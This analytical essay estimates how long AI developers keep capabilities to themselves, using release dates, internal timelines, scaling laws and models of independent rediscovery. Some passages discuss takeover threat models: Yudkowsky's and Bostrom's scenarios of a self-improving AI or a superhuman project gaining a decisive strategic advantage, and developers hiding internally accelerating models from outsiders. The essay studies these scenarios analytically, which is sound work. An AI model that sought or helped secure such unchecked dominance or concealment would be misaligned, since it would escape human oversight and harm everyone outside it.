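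The help can still be large, because a launch can show rivals which approaches to focus on. Suppose a company has ten promising approaches, only one of which works, and each takes two months to test. If it tests them one at a time in random order, it will take 5.5 tests, or 11 months, on average to find the one that works. If a rival's launch narrows the list to two, the average falls to 1.5 tests, or three months. The company finds the method itself either way, but the launch saves it eight months on average. Without the launch, it might also have stopped after a few failures.

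A record of a long, successful DeepSeek training run from before o1's release would show that the company hadn't needed the encouragement o1 provided, but no such record is public. Huang and colleagues write that o1 set off a worldwide race among companies and research institutions to reproduce it.

R1 then did the same for others, and its paper also described how it was trained. Sun told Scientific American that almost all of 2025's work on reinforcement learning in language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another".

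A rival's announcement can show a developer that a result is possible. This influence is easiest to rule out when the developer can prove it had the result before the rival announced anything, as Google can with the research assistant it demonstrated in August 2024.

### The cases compared

The table lists cases roughly from most to least independent. Evidence is strong if it includes both dated documents and an admission or credit from one of the parties, moderate if several indirect signs agree, and weak if it consists of little more than launch dates or one person's memory.

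| Case | Place on the scale | Evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go move predictors, 2014 | Shared published ancestry | Strong | One team's footnote, and different designs |
| Position interpolation, 2023 | Shared published ancestry | Strong | Dated posts, and Meta named the hobbyist |
| Image captioning, 2014 | Shared published ancestry | Moderate | Close dates and public ingredients |
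| ELMo and ULMFiT, 2017–2018 | Shared published ancestry | Moderate | Different designs, but uncertain starting dates |
| Fine-tuning on written steps, 2021 | Shared published ancestry | Moderate | Different starting points |
| Google's and OpenAI's deep research, 2024–2025 | Shared published ancestry | Moderate | Google's early demonstration and OpenAI staff's recollections |
| DeepSeek's and Moonshot's sparse attention, 2025 | Shared published ancestry | Moderate | Papers days apart, with different designs |
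| Hobbyists' step-by-step prompts, 2020 | Shared access to GPT-3 | Weak | Similar posts within weeks |
| R1 and Kimi k1.5, 2025 | Separate work after the same existence proof | Moderate | Same-day papers and different routes |
| R1's method after o1, 2025 | Existence proof and part of the principle | Moderate | Earlier algorithm and Chen's statement |
| Computer-use agents, 2024–2025 | Undecided; existence proof possible | Weak | Few starting dates |
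| Olympiad gold, 2025 | Undecided | Weak | Neither company published its method |
| Larger rotary base in Code Llama, 2023 | Undecided | Weak | Bloc97's post was already public |
| Mixture-of-experts models, 2023–2024 | Adopted from publications; rumour possible | Strong on publications, weak on the rumour | Papers name their predecessors |
| DarkForest after the 2014 Go papers | Built on publications | Strong | Its authors said so |
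| GPT and BERT, 2018 | Built on publications | Strong | Both papers credit earlier work |
| Chain-of-thought prompting after scratchpads, 2022 | Built on colleagues' work | Strong | A shared author and acknowledgements |
| Muon at Moonshot and DeepSeek, 2025–2026 | Built on publications | Strong | DeepSeek credited both predecessors |
| R1's pretraining data | Some indirect distillation | Strong on exposure, weak on its effect | DeepSeek's own admission |
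| The distilled o1 replica, 2024 | Distillation | Strong | Its authors said so |

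## How long one developer held a capability alone, 2015 to 2026

Observers usually measure a lead by comparing release dates, because developers seldom say when they first had a working model. But the gap between two releases also depends on how long each developer waited. Suppose that developer A has a capability in house at date I_A and releases it at date R_A, so that its wait is w_A = R_A − I_A. If developer B follows, the gap between the releases is

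R_B − R_A = (I_B − I_A) + (w_B − w_A).

I_B − I_A is the internal lead. With a three-month internal lead, outsiders see a lead of nine months if B waits six months longer than A to launch, and simultaneous launches if A waits three months longer than B.

GPT-3 and Gopher, a stronger language model from DeepMind, show how much this can matter. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and DeepMind published Gopher in December 2021, 19 months later. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study of nine such models, DeepMind had already produced Gopher in December 2020, so it waited 12 months. The study also estimates that the GPT-3 paper came out four months later than it could have. If testing and writing took another one to three months, OpenAI had the model between October and December 2019 and waited five to seven months. The internal lead was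 then between

19 − (12 − 5) = 12 months and 19 − (12 − 7) = 14 months.

The study's headline figure of seven months runs from GPT-3's publication to Gopher's completion. It fairly measures how soon a rival had a better model after reading about GPT-3, but it leaves out the months before publication, when only OpenAI knew about GPT-3.

### The documented waits

| Model | In house | Public | Wait |
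|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | October–December 2019 (estimate) | May 2020 | 5–7 months |
| Gopher | December 2020 | December 2021 | 12 months |
| First Claude | Spring 2022 | March 2023 | 10–12 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Project known by November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months from first reports |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About a month before the announcement | April 2026 (results only) | About 1 month |

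These waits don't all start from the same point. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, but the version customers got in March 2023 was not ready then. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, describes six months of work to make the model more factual and easier to steer, so some of the seven-month wait was ordinary development. Even so, people at OpenAI knew from August how capable the underlying model was, and they launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with the weaker GPT-3.5.

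The figure for o1 is less precise. Buck and Anders write that OpenAI kept the model secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed. Q* could have started earlier, and it could have been far from matching o1 at that point. The ten-month figure measures how long outsiders had heard of the project, which may be quite different from how long OpenAI had the capability.

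In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic says that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude to customers once the gap with publicly available models had narrowed. According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added in 2026 that an early release could have pushed other companies into a race. Both accounts flatter Anthropic, and the company gave them after ChatGPT's success, when it had reason to present its late start as a choice.

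Launch dates don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic built its chatbot first. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three and a half months before Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. But Anthropic had trained a version of Claude at least six months before ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI may have had something similar by then too.

### Who knew the Chinchilla result

Developers can also keep a technique to themselves, as Buck and Anders claim OpenAI and Anthropic did with the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them in March 2022.

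The laws replaced earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had concluded that most of any extra compute should go into size. For ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about 5.4 times larger and using only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind trained over 400 models and found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute.

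One of DeepMind's three methods fitted a formula to the loss, L, of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the error that no model can avoid, A/N^α the extra error from having too few parameters, and B/D^β the extra error from too little text. Since compute is 6 × N × D, making the model 1 per cent larger means using about 1 per cent less text. The best split is the point where the gain from the larger model exactly cancels the loss from the missing text:

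α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The best N is therefore proportional to compute raised to the power β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, this exponent is one half, and parameters and text grow at the same rate.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked this method by reconstructing the data from DeepMind's charts. DeepMind had published an α of 0.34 and a β of 0.28, which give a power of 0.45 and conflict with its other two methods. Its margins of error were also far too narrow, since they would have required over 600,000 experiments and DeepMind probably ran fewer than 500. These errors arose partly because the fitting program stopped too early. The corrected values, 0.35 and 0.37, give a power of 0.51, so the main result holds even though the published formula was wrong.

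DeepMind tested its new scaling laws by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, similar to the 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Rethink Priorities estimates that a developer using the new laws could match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute, so knowing them early would have been worth a lot of money.

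A careful team could plausibly have found the laws alone. *Is the scaling race finally on*, a forum post written the week after DeepMind's paper, attributes the change mostly to better learning-rate schedules and a newer optimiser. A schedule shrinks the adjustments to the weights as training nears its end. A run stopped before then produces a worse model than a run planned for that length, so results taken from the middle of long runs are misleading. Any developer that retuned its schedules for short runs might have noticed this.

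Good first-hand evidence is missing, however. Buck and Anders name no source. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of model size, training compute or data, citing competition and safety. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable. It also wrote that several of its founders had developed the earlier scaling laws in 2019 and led the work on GPT-3. Those founders were therefore well placed to spot an error in the laws. If they spotted it before they left OpenAI, both companies' knowledge came from a single discovery. The claim is plausible, but it is hearsay and can't support a count of three independent discoveries.

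### Four leads of about a year

AlphaGo, GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and GPT-4 are the best candidates for a lead of a year or more.

| System | What was unmatched | First match | Lead by public dates | Lead by internal dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Beating a professional without a handicap | DeepZenGo, November 2016 | 10 months | At most 13 months |
| GPT-3 | General skill at language tasks | Gopher | 19 months | 12–14 months |
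| AlphaFold 2 | Predicting protein shapes almost as accurately as experiments | None known before DeepMind released the code | At least 7 months | At least 10 months |
| GPT-4 | Score on a combined index of tests | Claude 3 Opus | 352 days | 12–19 months |

**AlphaGo.** The first result comparable to AlphaGo's October 2015 win over Fan Hui came in November 2016, when the Japanese program DeepZenGo won one of its three games against Cho Chikun, a former champion. Fine Art, from the Chinese company Tencent, beat the young Japanese professional Ichiriki Ryo in March 2017. Both developers could read DeepMind's January 2016 *Nature* paper, so catching up took about ten months from the method's publication. They had caught up only with the 2015 version of AlphaGo. Around New Year 2017, a newer version won 60 fast online games in a row against top players.

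Few organisations were trying hard, since there was little money in Go programs. Facebook's DarkForest paper had two authors, compared with twenty on DeepMind's AlphaGo paper. Facebook did better once it put more effort in. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. By May 2018 Facebook had an open program of the same kind that beat leading professionals.

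Most developers couldn't afford to match GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million and that computing for the whole project cost $49 million, with a range of $15 million to $130 million. Lack of expertise was the next obstacle. The first successful replication, Meta's OPT-175B, appeared in May 2022, two years after the original. By then, better chips and published software had reduced the cost of the final run to about $1.7 million.

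DeepMind and Google already had the money, chips and engineers. According to Rethink Priorities, they were held up because they did not realise how useful models like GPT-3 were or how predictably they improved with size. Publicity about GPT-3 then sped up the whole field. Rethink Priorities guesses that, without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have taken six months to either discover the scaling laws or build a model as capable as GPT-3, but its range of one to 18 months is wide enough to support very different conclusions.

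**AlphaFold 2** predicts the shape a protein chain folds into from the sequence of the chain's links. DeepMind entered it in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the results, released on 30 November 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and no other team came close. A score of about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment.

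David Baker's group at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold after hearing DeepMind outline its approach at the contest. They released a preprint in June 2021, but their program was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. DeepMind's lead ended on 15 July, when it published its full method and code and anyone could run AlphaFold 2. DeepMind had made its contest predictions by the end of August 2020, so it had held the capability alone for at least ten and a half months. Outside groups trained their own versions to similar accuracy in 2022 by following the published method.

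The known protein structures were public, and training took under two weeks on 128 processor cores, so neither data nor the amount of computing can explain this lead. But DeepMind had put together a large team of specialists and engineers for one problem, while its competitors were mostly university groups.

**GPT-4.** The research organisation Epoch AI combines over 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. That date comes from the model's name, and Anthropic announced the model four days later. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026) also shows Claude 3 Opus overtaking GPT-4 in March 2024, in a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Google claimed in December 2023 that its Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 on most tests, which would shorten the lead to about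 nine months, but customers couldn't use Gemini Ultra until February 2024.

The internal lead was probably longer. Claude 3's training data ran to August 2023, so its pretraining can't have ended before then. GPT-4's pretraining had ended a year earlier. The interval was between 12 and 19 months, depending on how soon Anthropic finished.

Cost and preparation seem the most likely reasons. OpenAI had spent two years rebuilding its software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division, and its competitors needed time to raise money and buy chips. OpenAI also kept the model's design secret, but rumours that it was a mixture of experts had spread among its rivals by mid-2023, so it is hard to say how much time the secrecy gained.

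In all four cases, one developer had committed to a goal before its rivals took it seriously or could pay for it. These cases aren't evidence that a secret idea held rivals back for a year, because DeepMind published the methods behind AlphaGo and AlphaFold, and the main ideas behind GPT-3 were public.

### Shorter leads since 2024

After GPT-4 lost the top place on Epoch's index, 17 models had led it by June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, o1's, lasted 98 days.

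Seven weeks is too short a measure of a developer's lead, because a company often replaces its own model at the top. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, and the company led for 194 days in all. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI also seems to have led for 216 days, from the release of o3 on 16 April 2025 until the release of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November.

A developer can stay in the lead without holding a capability alone, since a rival may reach the leader's old level while the leader moves ahead. The table uses Epoch's scores and release dates to show how long other developers took to reach a given score.

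| Model | Release | Score | First rival to reach it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | Grok 4 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |

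These leads lasted between three and 15 weeks, compared with a year for GPT-4. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026, and the two models' scores differ by only 0.3 points.

The exact numbers of days are not very reliable. Epoch's margin of error runs from 147.3 to 156.3 for GPT-5 and from 150.9 to 160.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, so many changes of leader could be noise. Epoch says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also updates past scores as it adds tests.

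The choice of starting date can affect the measured lead more than the scores do. OpenAI first demonstrated o3 on 20 December 2024, almost four months before customers could use it. xAI's Grok 4 matched it 201 days after the demonstration, or 84 days after the release. The released version differed somewhat from the demonstrated one, so the true figure is probably between the two.

Other measures show several developers close together at the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that in mid-July the top three models on the firm's own index, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, came from three different developers and scored within three points of each other. Six developers had a model scoring above 50, up from two in early June.

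The leading group has kept a longer lead over everyone else. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on its index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max fits this pattern, scoring 153.2 in May 2026, six months after Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4. Open-weights models have been closer, trailing the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. An American company that comes second is therefore a few weeks behind, but a developer with fewer chips can be half a year behind.

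### Two models on one cyber range

Index scores combine many skills, so a developer could be far ahead in one without leading by much overall. The clearest recent candidate for such a lead was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and at first gave access only to selected partners.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, practice networks that a model tries to break into. Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in full, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same one within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and the two companies' announcements were at most 22 days apart.

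This is better evidence than an index score, because both models faced the same concrete task. But finishing a range only shows that a model can carry out that attack at least sometimes. Two models that both finish may differ a lot in how often they succeed or how well they would do against defended networks.

Measured by internal dates, the gap could also have been wider. Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview to its own staff about a month before it published results. If OpenAI finished GPT-5.5 only just before releasing it, Anthropic's internal lead could have been as long as seven or eight weeks. But if OpenAI already had GPT-5.5 internally in early March, Anthropic may have had no lead.

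### What 2.5 months of inside knowledge means

Buck estimated the value of inside knowledge by comparing two imaginary offers. One is a job at a frontier company, with all the private information that comes with it. The other is a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise learn over the next *n* months. He judged that the offers would be equally useful for making AI safe if *n* were 2.5.

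He ranked three kinds of information by importance. First was how companies train models to behave safely, which outsiders see little of. Early knowledge of what new models can do came second, with GPT-4 and o1 as the main examples. New algorithms and designs came last, because he thinks companies have few big secrets and most design changes matter little for safety. Company staff he asked gave a similar median figure, but he didn't survey them properly and says he isn't very sure of the number.

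The estimate therefore can't measure any company's lead. An employee learns mainly about one company, and internal barriers hide some of that. Buck guesses that a technical employee gets more than half of the advantage a chief executive has over an outside researcher. He also left out the benefit of using unreleased models for research. The 2.5 months is also an average over many facts, most of which outsiders soon hear about, so one company could still have a single secret for ten months.

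Some readers thought the estimate left out important factors. In the replies to Buck and Anders, one commenter wrote that people inside a company often work on an idea for years before the company knows whether it will succeed. The commenter also believed that many trade secrets had stayed out of public research, and that far more information flowed between the big companies than from them to open-source developers. If so, rivals could be close together because they share secrets that outsiders don't have. The commenter couldn't reconcile this with how well open models perform, but suggested that distillation might explain their performance. Another commenter pointed out that researchers learn more from running experiments than from reading about them, which would make inside access worth more than estimated.

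### Could a longer lead be hidden?

Two developers that release a capability seven weeks apart may have reached it much further apart, and in either order. Suppose developers wait between one and seven months to release a capability after reaching it, roughly the waits for Mythos Preview and GPT-4 respectively. If the first to release waited seven months and the second waited one, the first had the capability about seven and a half months earlier. If the waits were reversed, the second had it more than four months before the first.

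Buck and Anders think such long waits have become less likely because competition is so strong that companies now tend to release models soon after training and testing them. They write that OpenAI probably couldn't hold back a leading model for seven months again. The close scores of 2025 and 2026 support this, since a company that delays releasing a model risks losing customers to a rival with an equal one.

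Mythos Preview is a partial exception. Anthropic told the public about the model long before it was generally available, so rivals and governments knew what it could do. Its use also had visible effects. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release. Many people would notice effects this large even if the developer said nothing.

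Withheld models distort the record, though, because they can hide their developer's lead and make a competitor's look longer. Epoch lists an early version of Mythos Preview but gives it no score, so it can't appear among the index's leaders. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have had an 84-day lead until Claude Opus 4.8 came out in late May. But Anthropic may have had a model at least as good in house since March, in which case most of that lead never existed.

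A hidden lead would be most likely if one company moved clearly ahead, for example because its own models were speeding up its research. It would then have less reason to release those models. In *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a forum debate on this possibility, one participant argued that companies may keep their best models internal because new users would bring them less benefit and cheaper models can do much of the work. Another replied that competition already drives heavy investment and asked why that would change. Neither had evidence from a company that was far ahead.

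Outsiders would have little evidence in such a case, because a model that only writes research code for its developer produces no customer reviews, test scores or wave of vulnerability reports. Buck and Anders mention one exception, California's SB-53 law, which requires companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks from models they use internally. State officials could therefore learn about some unreleased models before competitors do.

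## Would leads stay small if nothing leaked?

All the leads in the record, from a few weeks to 19 months, arose while papers, staff and rumours were moving between developers. They don't show how far apart the developers would have been if each had worked in isolation, and several well-known forecasts about AI depend on the size of that gap.

### Forecasts from 2008 to 2024

In December 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, debated whether one AI could get far ahead of all others. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite its own code might become vastly more capable within weeks or even hours. In the posts collected with *Hard Takeoff* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008), he argued that such improvements "are likely to stay local". AI projects at the time had such different designs that one program couldn't use what another had learned, so programmers usually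 started afresh. He thought a change to one program's code would be just as hard to transfer to another. He made a partial exception for major insights, such as a new general algorithm, but noted that only a few algorithms had come into wide use.

Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and then settle on a standard one. He expected AI developers to do the same and to share improvements, and thought "naturally occurring info leaks" would also limit the inequality between them. He doubted there were enough big secrets for one project to win alone. If a project found twenty deep insights and each doubled its system's effectiveness, the total gain would be a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough for the takeover Yudkowsky feared.

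In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a project that built a vastly superhuman machine months before its rivals might have enough time to stop them from ever catching up, according to a 2020 chapter summary also titled *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases a common objection, that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, and that trade and stolen technology will keep rivals close behind. This objection is weaker if nobody can steal technology.

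In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner urged American companies to guard their algorithmic secrets. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes him as saying that a "decisive economic and military advantage" is at stake. His argument depends on other developers rarely rediscovering those secrets on their own.

Improvements have plainly spread between developers, as with mixtures of experts and Muon, though this record can't show what a self-improving or superhuman machine would do. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, concludes that Hanson "probably does a little better", partly because networks have turned out to share learned content fairly easily. Some commenters disagreed, pointing out that developers still train most models without reusing earlier ones, and that merging two models by averaging their weights works only if both began from the same early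 training.

Hanson was clearly closer to right about techniques, as opposed to learned content. Nearly all language models are now transformers, so engineers can move a good idea from one model to another. But he expected leaks to help keep developers level, so short leads fit his forecast whether or not rivals would soon have found the same ideas on their own. Testing Aschenbrenner's assumption requires estimating how quickly rivals rediscover techniques independently.

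### A model of rediscovery

Suppose that n developers are looking for the same idea without any contact, and that each has the same constant chance of finding it, at a rate of λ per year. Each would need 1/λ years on average if it were alone. The first success comes after 1/(nλ) years on average. The other n − 1 developers then continue at the same rate, so the average gap between the first finder and the second is

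1 / ((n − 1) × λ).

If each developer working alone would need an average of 24 months, the first of five developers succeeds after 4.8 months on average, and the second succeeds 6 months later. With only two developers, the average gap is 24 months. Adding competitors therefore shortens leads even if none of them is especially good at research.

Individual gaps vary a great deal around the average. The chance that a gap lasts longer than t is e^(−t/g), where g is the average gap. If g is six months, half of all gaps are shorter than 4.2 months, but the first finder would still keep 13.5 per cent of ideas to itself for more than a year.

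The formula can also give the rivals' combined rate from the average lead. If the average lead were four months, the gap between o1 and R1, the combined rate would be 3 per year, which is 30 times Clancy's illustrative figure of 10 per cent a year for important ideas. Either AI ideas are unusually ripe for discovery, or leaks and other help from the leader account for much of that rate. The table shows how long the average lead would be without leaks, depending on how much of the combined rate is due to them.

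| Share of the rate due to leaks | Rediscovery rate per year | Average lead without leaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 months |
| Half | 1.5 | 8 months |
| Three quarters | 0.75 | 16 months |
| 90% | 0.3 | 40 months |
| 97% | 0.1 | 10 years |

Stopping leaks makes a dramatic difference only if they account for most of the rate.

A rediscovery rate far above 10 per cent is believable, because popular problems attract many more researchers than ordinary ones. If rediscovery rose in proportion to the nearly 50-fold crowding around the most popular proteins, a typical rate of 2.5 per cent a year would become about 1.25 rediscoveries a year, which implies a lead of about ten months. This is a rough extrapolation from biology, but it suggests that crowding alone could explain leads of less than a year. A four-month lead would require even more crowding, or some leaks.

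### Twenty ideas

A strong model depends on many ideas, and secrecy affects a collection of ideas differently from a single one. Suppose there are 20 useful ideas and each developer, working in isolation, has found a different half of them, so that any two developers have only about five ideas in common. If five developers pooled their findings, an idea would be missing only if all five had missed it, which has a probability of 1/32, so the pool would hold about 19 ideas.

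A sealed developer that searched at twice the normal rate would miss each idea with probability 1/4, so it would hold 15 of the 20 ideas, compared with 10 for an ordinary rival. If every idea doubles effectiveness, as Hanson assumes, the five extra ideas would make its system 2⁵, or 32, times as effective as the rival's. This advantage would disappear if everyone shared everything.

Secrecy also slows the leader down. If an ordinary developer needs 24 months on average to find any given idea alone, the fast developer collects its 15 ideas in 16.6 months, and an ordinary rival needs 33. If the fast developer pooled ideas with four ordinary developers, it would have 15 after 5.5 months. Working in secret therefore gives it a lead of nearly 17 months over each rival, but it finishes 11 months later than it would have in the pool. A company that cares mainly about beating its competitors might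 accept that, but one that wants the technology soon would not.

Leads can also build up if each idea depends on the previous one. Suppose developers must find 20 ideas in a fixed order, and each idea takes a month on average. Two equal developers who share nothing will finish about five months apart by luck alone. A developer twice as fast will finish ten months ahead. If every idea leaked as soon as someone found it, they would all finish together.

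### Where the assumptions matter

The model assumes that a developer's chance of success is constant and doesn't depend on what happens to the others. Shared prerequisites break this assumption. Suppose again that an idea takes a lone developer 24 months on average, but that 22 of those months are spent waiting for something everyone needs, such as a faster chip, and only two are spent searching. All the developers start searching when the chip arrives. The average gap then falls from 24 months to two for two developers, and from six months to half a month for five.

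Reasoning models fit this pattern fairly well, since several developers had strong enough base models by 2024 and would have had them without leaks. But those base models relied heavily on published research, including the transformer, which most developers wouldn't have had if nothing had been shared since 2017. If developers stopped sharing today, they could still use the existing literature for years, so leads would probably lengthen slowly as it became outdated.

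The model also assumes that everyone is looking for the idea. But a company may have dismissed it, as many language researchers dismissed fine-tuning before 2018, which leaves its discovery rate close to zero. A competitor's launch can show such a company that the idea works. Security measures can't prevent this unless the leader also keeps its product off the market.

Outsiders' estimates of the gap are biased downwards, because people notice a shared technique only once a second developer has it. Suppose the average gap is five years, but observers count only ideas that a rival matched within a year. They see only 18 per cent of the ideas, with an average gap of 5.8 months, and may conclude that nothing stays exclusive for long. This bias matters less for famous capabilities such as GPT-4's, which everyone knew about before a rival matched them. It could be large for training methods that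 a company never mentions.

### Discoveries behind real barriers

Two discoveries in cryptography come close to a case where nothing leaked, because governments kept them secret for many years. Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 1970 that this was possible. His colleagues couldn't find a practical method until 1973, when Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, found one within a day of hearing about the problem. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a key in public. The agency revealed none of this until 1997.

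Outsiders found all three results without GCHQ's help. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and Williamson's method in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found Cocks's method in 1977. The gaps were about six, two and four years. Their average of four years implies a rediscovery rate of 0.25 per year, two and a half times Clancy's figure but a twelfth of the 3 per year implied by a four-month gap. The three gaps aren't separate tests, since Diffie and Hellman's publication of the idea led Rivest and his colleagues to look for a method.

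Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer. It is a way to attack a cipher by studying how small differences between messages affect their encrypted versions. IBM's researchers found it by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the American standard. They learned that the US National Security Agency already knew about it, and they kept quiet at the agency's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990, about 16 years later, although the cipher had been public since the 1970s.

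A single gap gives only a loose estimate of a rate. If the rate was constant, a gap of 16 years is compatible with any rate from 0.002 to 0.23 per year, at 95 per cent confidence. Even the highest of these is far below 3 per year. But people remember this case because the secret lasted so long, and few researchers outside government worked on ciphers in the 1970s, whereas many more people in AI are looking for the same things.

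Wars and political barriers have also separated whole scientific communities. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) of the First World War, when scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. Judging by paper titles, the two sides' work also became less alike with each year of the war. They stopped diverging once journals circulated again, but their topics did not fully converge.

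The Iron Curtain limited contact between Soviet and American mathematicians for longer. Borjas and Doran (2012) describe how Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up areas of mathematics in Moscow that few Americans worked on. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked every American he thought might help. When he asked a Soviet mathematician, he learned that the man's colleagues had already done a lot of work on such problems. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians cited Soviet papers much more often.

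Isolation therefore changes what people look for as well as how soon they find it. The model of rediscovery leaves this out, because everyone in it has the same list of ideas. AI developers would probably diverge less than wartime scientists did, since customers and public tests would still give them common goals. Their methods could diverge much further, though, and two companies with equally good products might then each have techniques the other had never tried.

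Clancy notes that the total number of mathematics papers and their citations hardly changed after 1990, which is puzzling if rediscovery is as rare as 2 or 3 per cent a year. At that rate, most Soviet results should have been new to Americans, and one might expect American mathematics to have advanced sharply. The most important results may have crossed the Iron Curtain earlier, or Americans may have found them independently.

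A change in American patent rules tested the opposite case, in which inventors could see each other's work sooner. In 2000 the patent office began publishing most applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent, which could take years. Lück and colleagues (2020) found that the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent. Inventors had been duplicating some work because they couldn't see what others had done, but most of the overlap had other causes.

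### What private know-how is worth

If leaks stopped, a rival could still make up for a missing technique by using more compute. The best evidence on this trade-off comes from Mertens and colleagues, who found that compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. They fitted this equation to 809 models:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder,

where y is the model's exam score after a correction for guessing, C is its training compute and a is a constant. The period term captures progress that all developers shared, and the developer term captures private know-how. A developer term of ν is worth as much as multiplying compute by 10^(ν/0.79). Microsoft's term of 1.41, for example, is worth a factor of about 61 compared with small developers.

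The finding about the frontier rests on two models, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 per cent for the first to 84.6 per cent for the second, or by 2.5 on the left-hand side of the equation. Additional compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole rise. Shared progress contributed 0.7 and the difference between the two companies' know-how 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's own standards subtracted 1.3.

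Private know-how may still have mattered more than this suggests. The equation gives OpenAI a developer term of 0.805, equivalent to about ten times as much compute, but the standard error is 0.692. If the coefficient on compute is exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.2 times as much compute to about 550 times, so we can't tell from the data whether OpenAI had a huge private advantage or none. The data also rely on outsiders' estimates of how much compute closed models used, though the main pattern was the same without them. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, and report that progress at the frontier depends less on compute when they include these models.

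All these developer effects come from a period when techniques leaked and companies published some of their work. They measure the know-how that stayed private anyway, and would presumably be larger if nothing had leaked.

The growth of compute limits how long a single secret can keep a rival behind. If a secret makes training M times as efficient, and every developer's compute grows by a factor of G a year, a rival without the secret reaches the leader's present level after

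ln M / ln G years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that training compute at the frontier has grown roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, a secret worth a factor of 3 in compute gives a lead of about 8 months, and one worth a factor of 10 gives about 17 months, even if no rival ever discovers it. The lead stays the same length because the leader's compute is growing too. Rivals would need 26 months to overcome the 32-fold advantage from five extra ideas.

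This calculation works only for skills that improve with more compute. A larger pretraining run might never have reproduced what o1 learned from reinforcement learning. The lead would also last longer if growth in compute slowed, or if the leader could buy chips that its rivals couldn't.

### The cost of stopping leaks

Preventing all leaks would be expensive and probably impossible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways outsiders could obtain an algorithmic secret, many of which don't involve computers. The experts they consulted thought approaches through people, such as careless conversations and conference talks, were highly feasible even for attackers with few resources.

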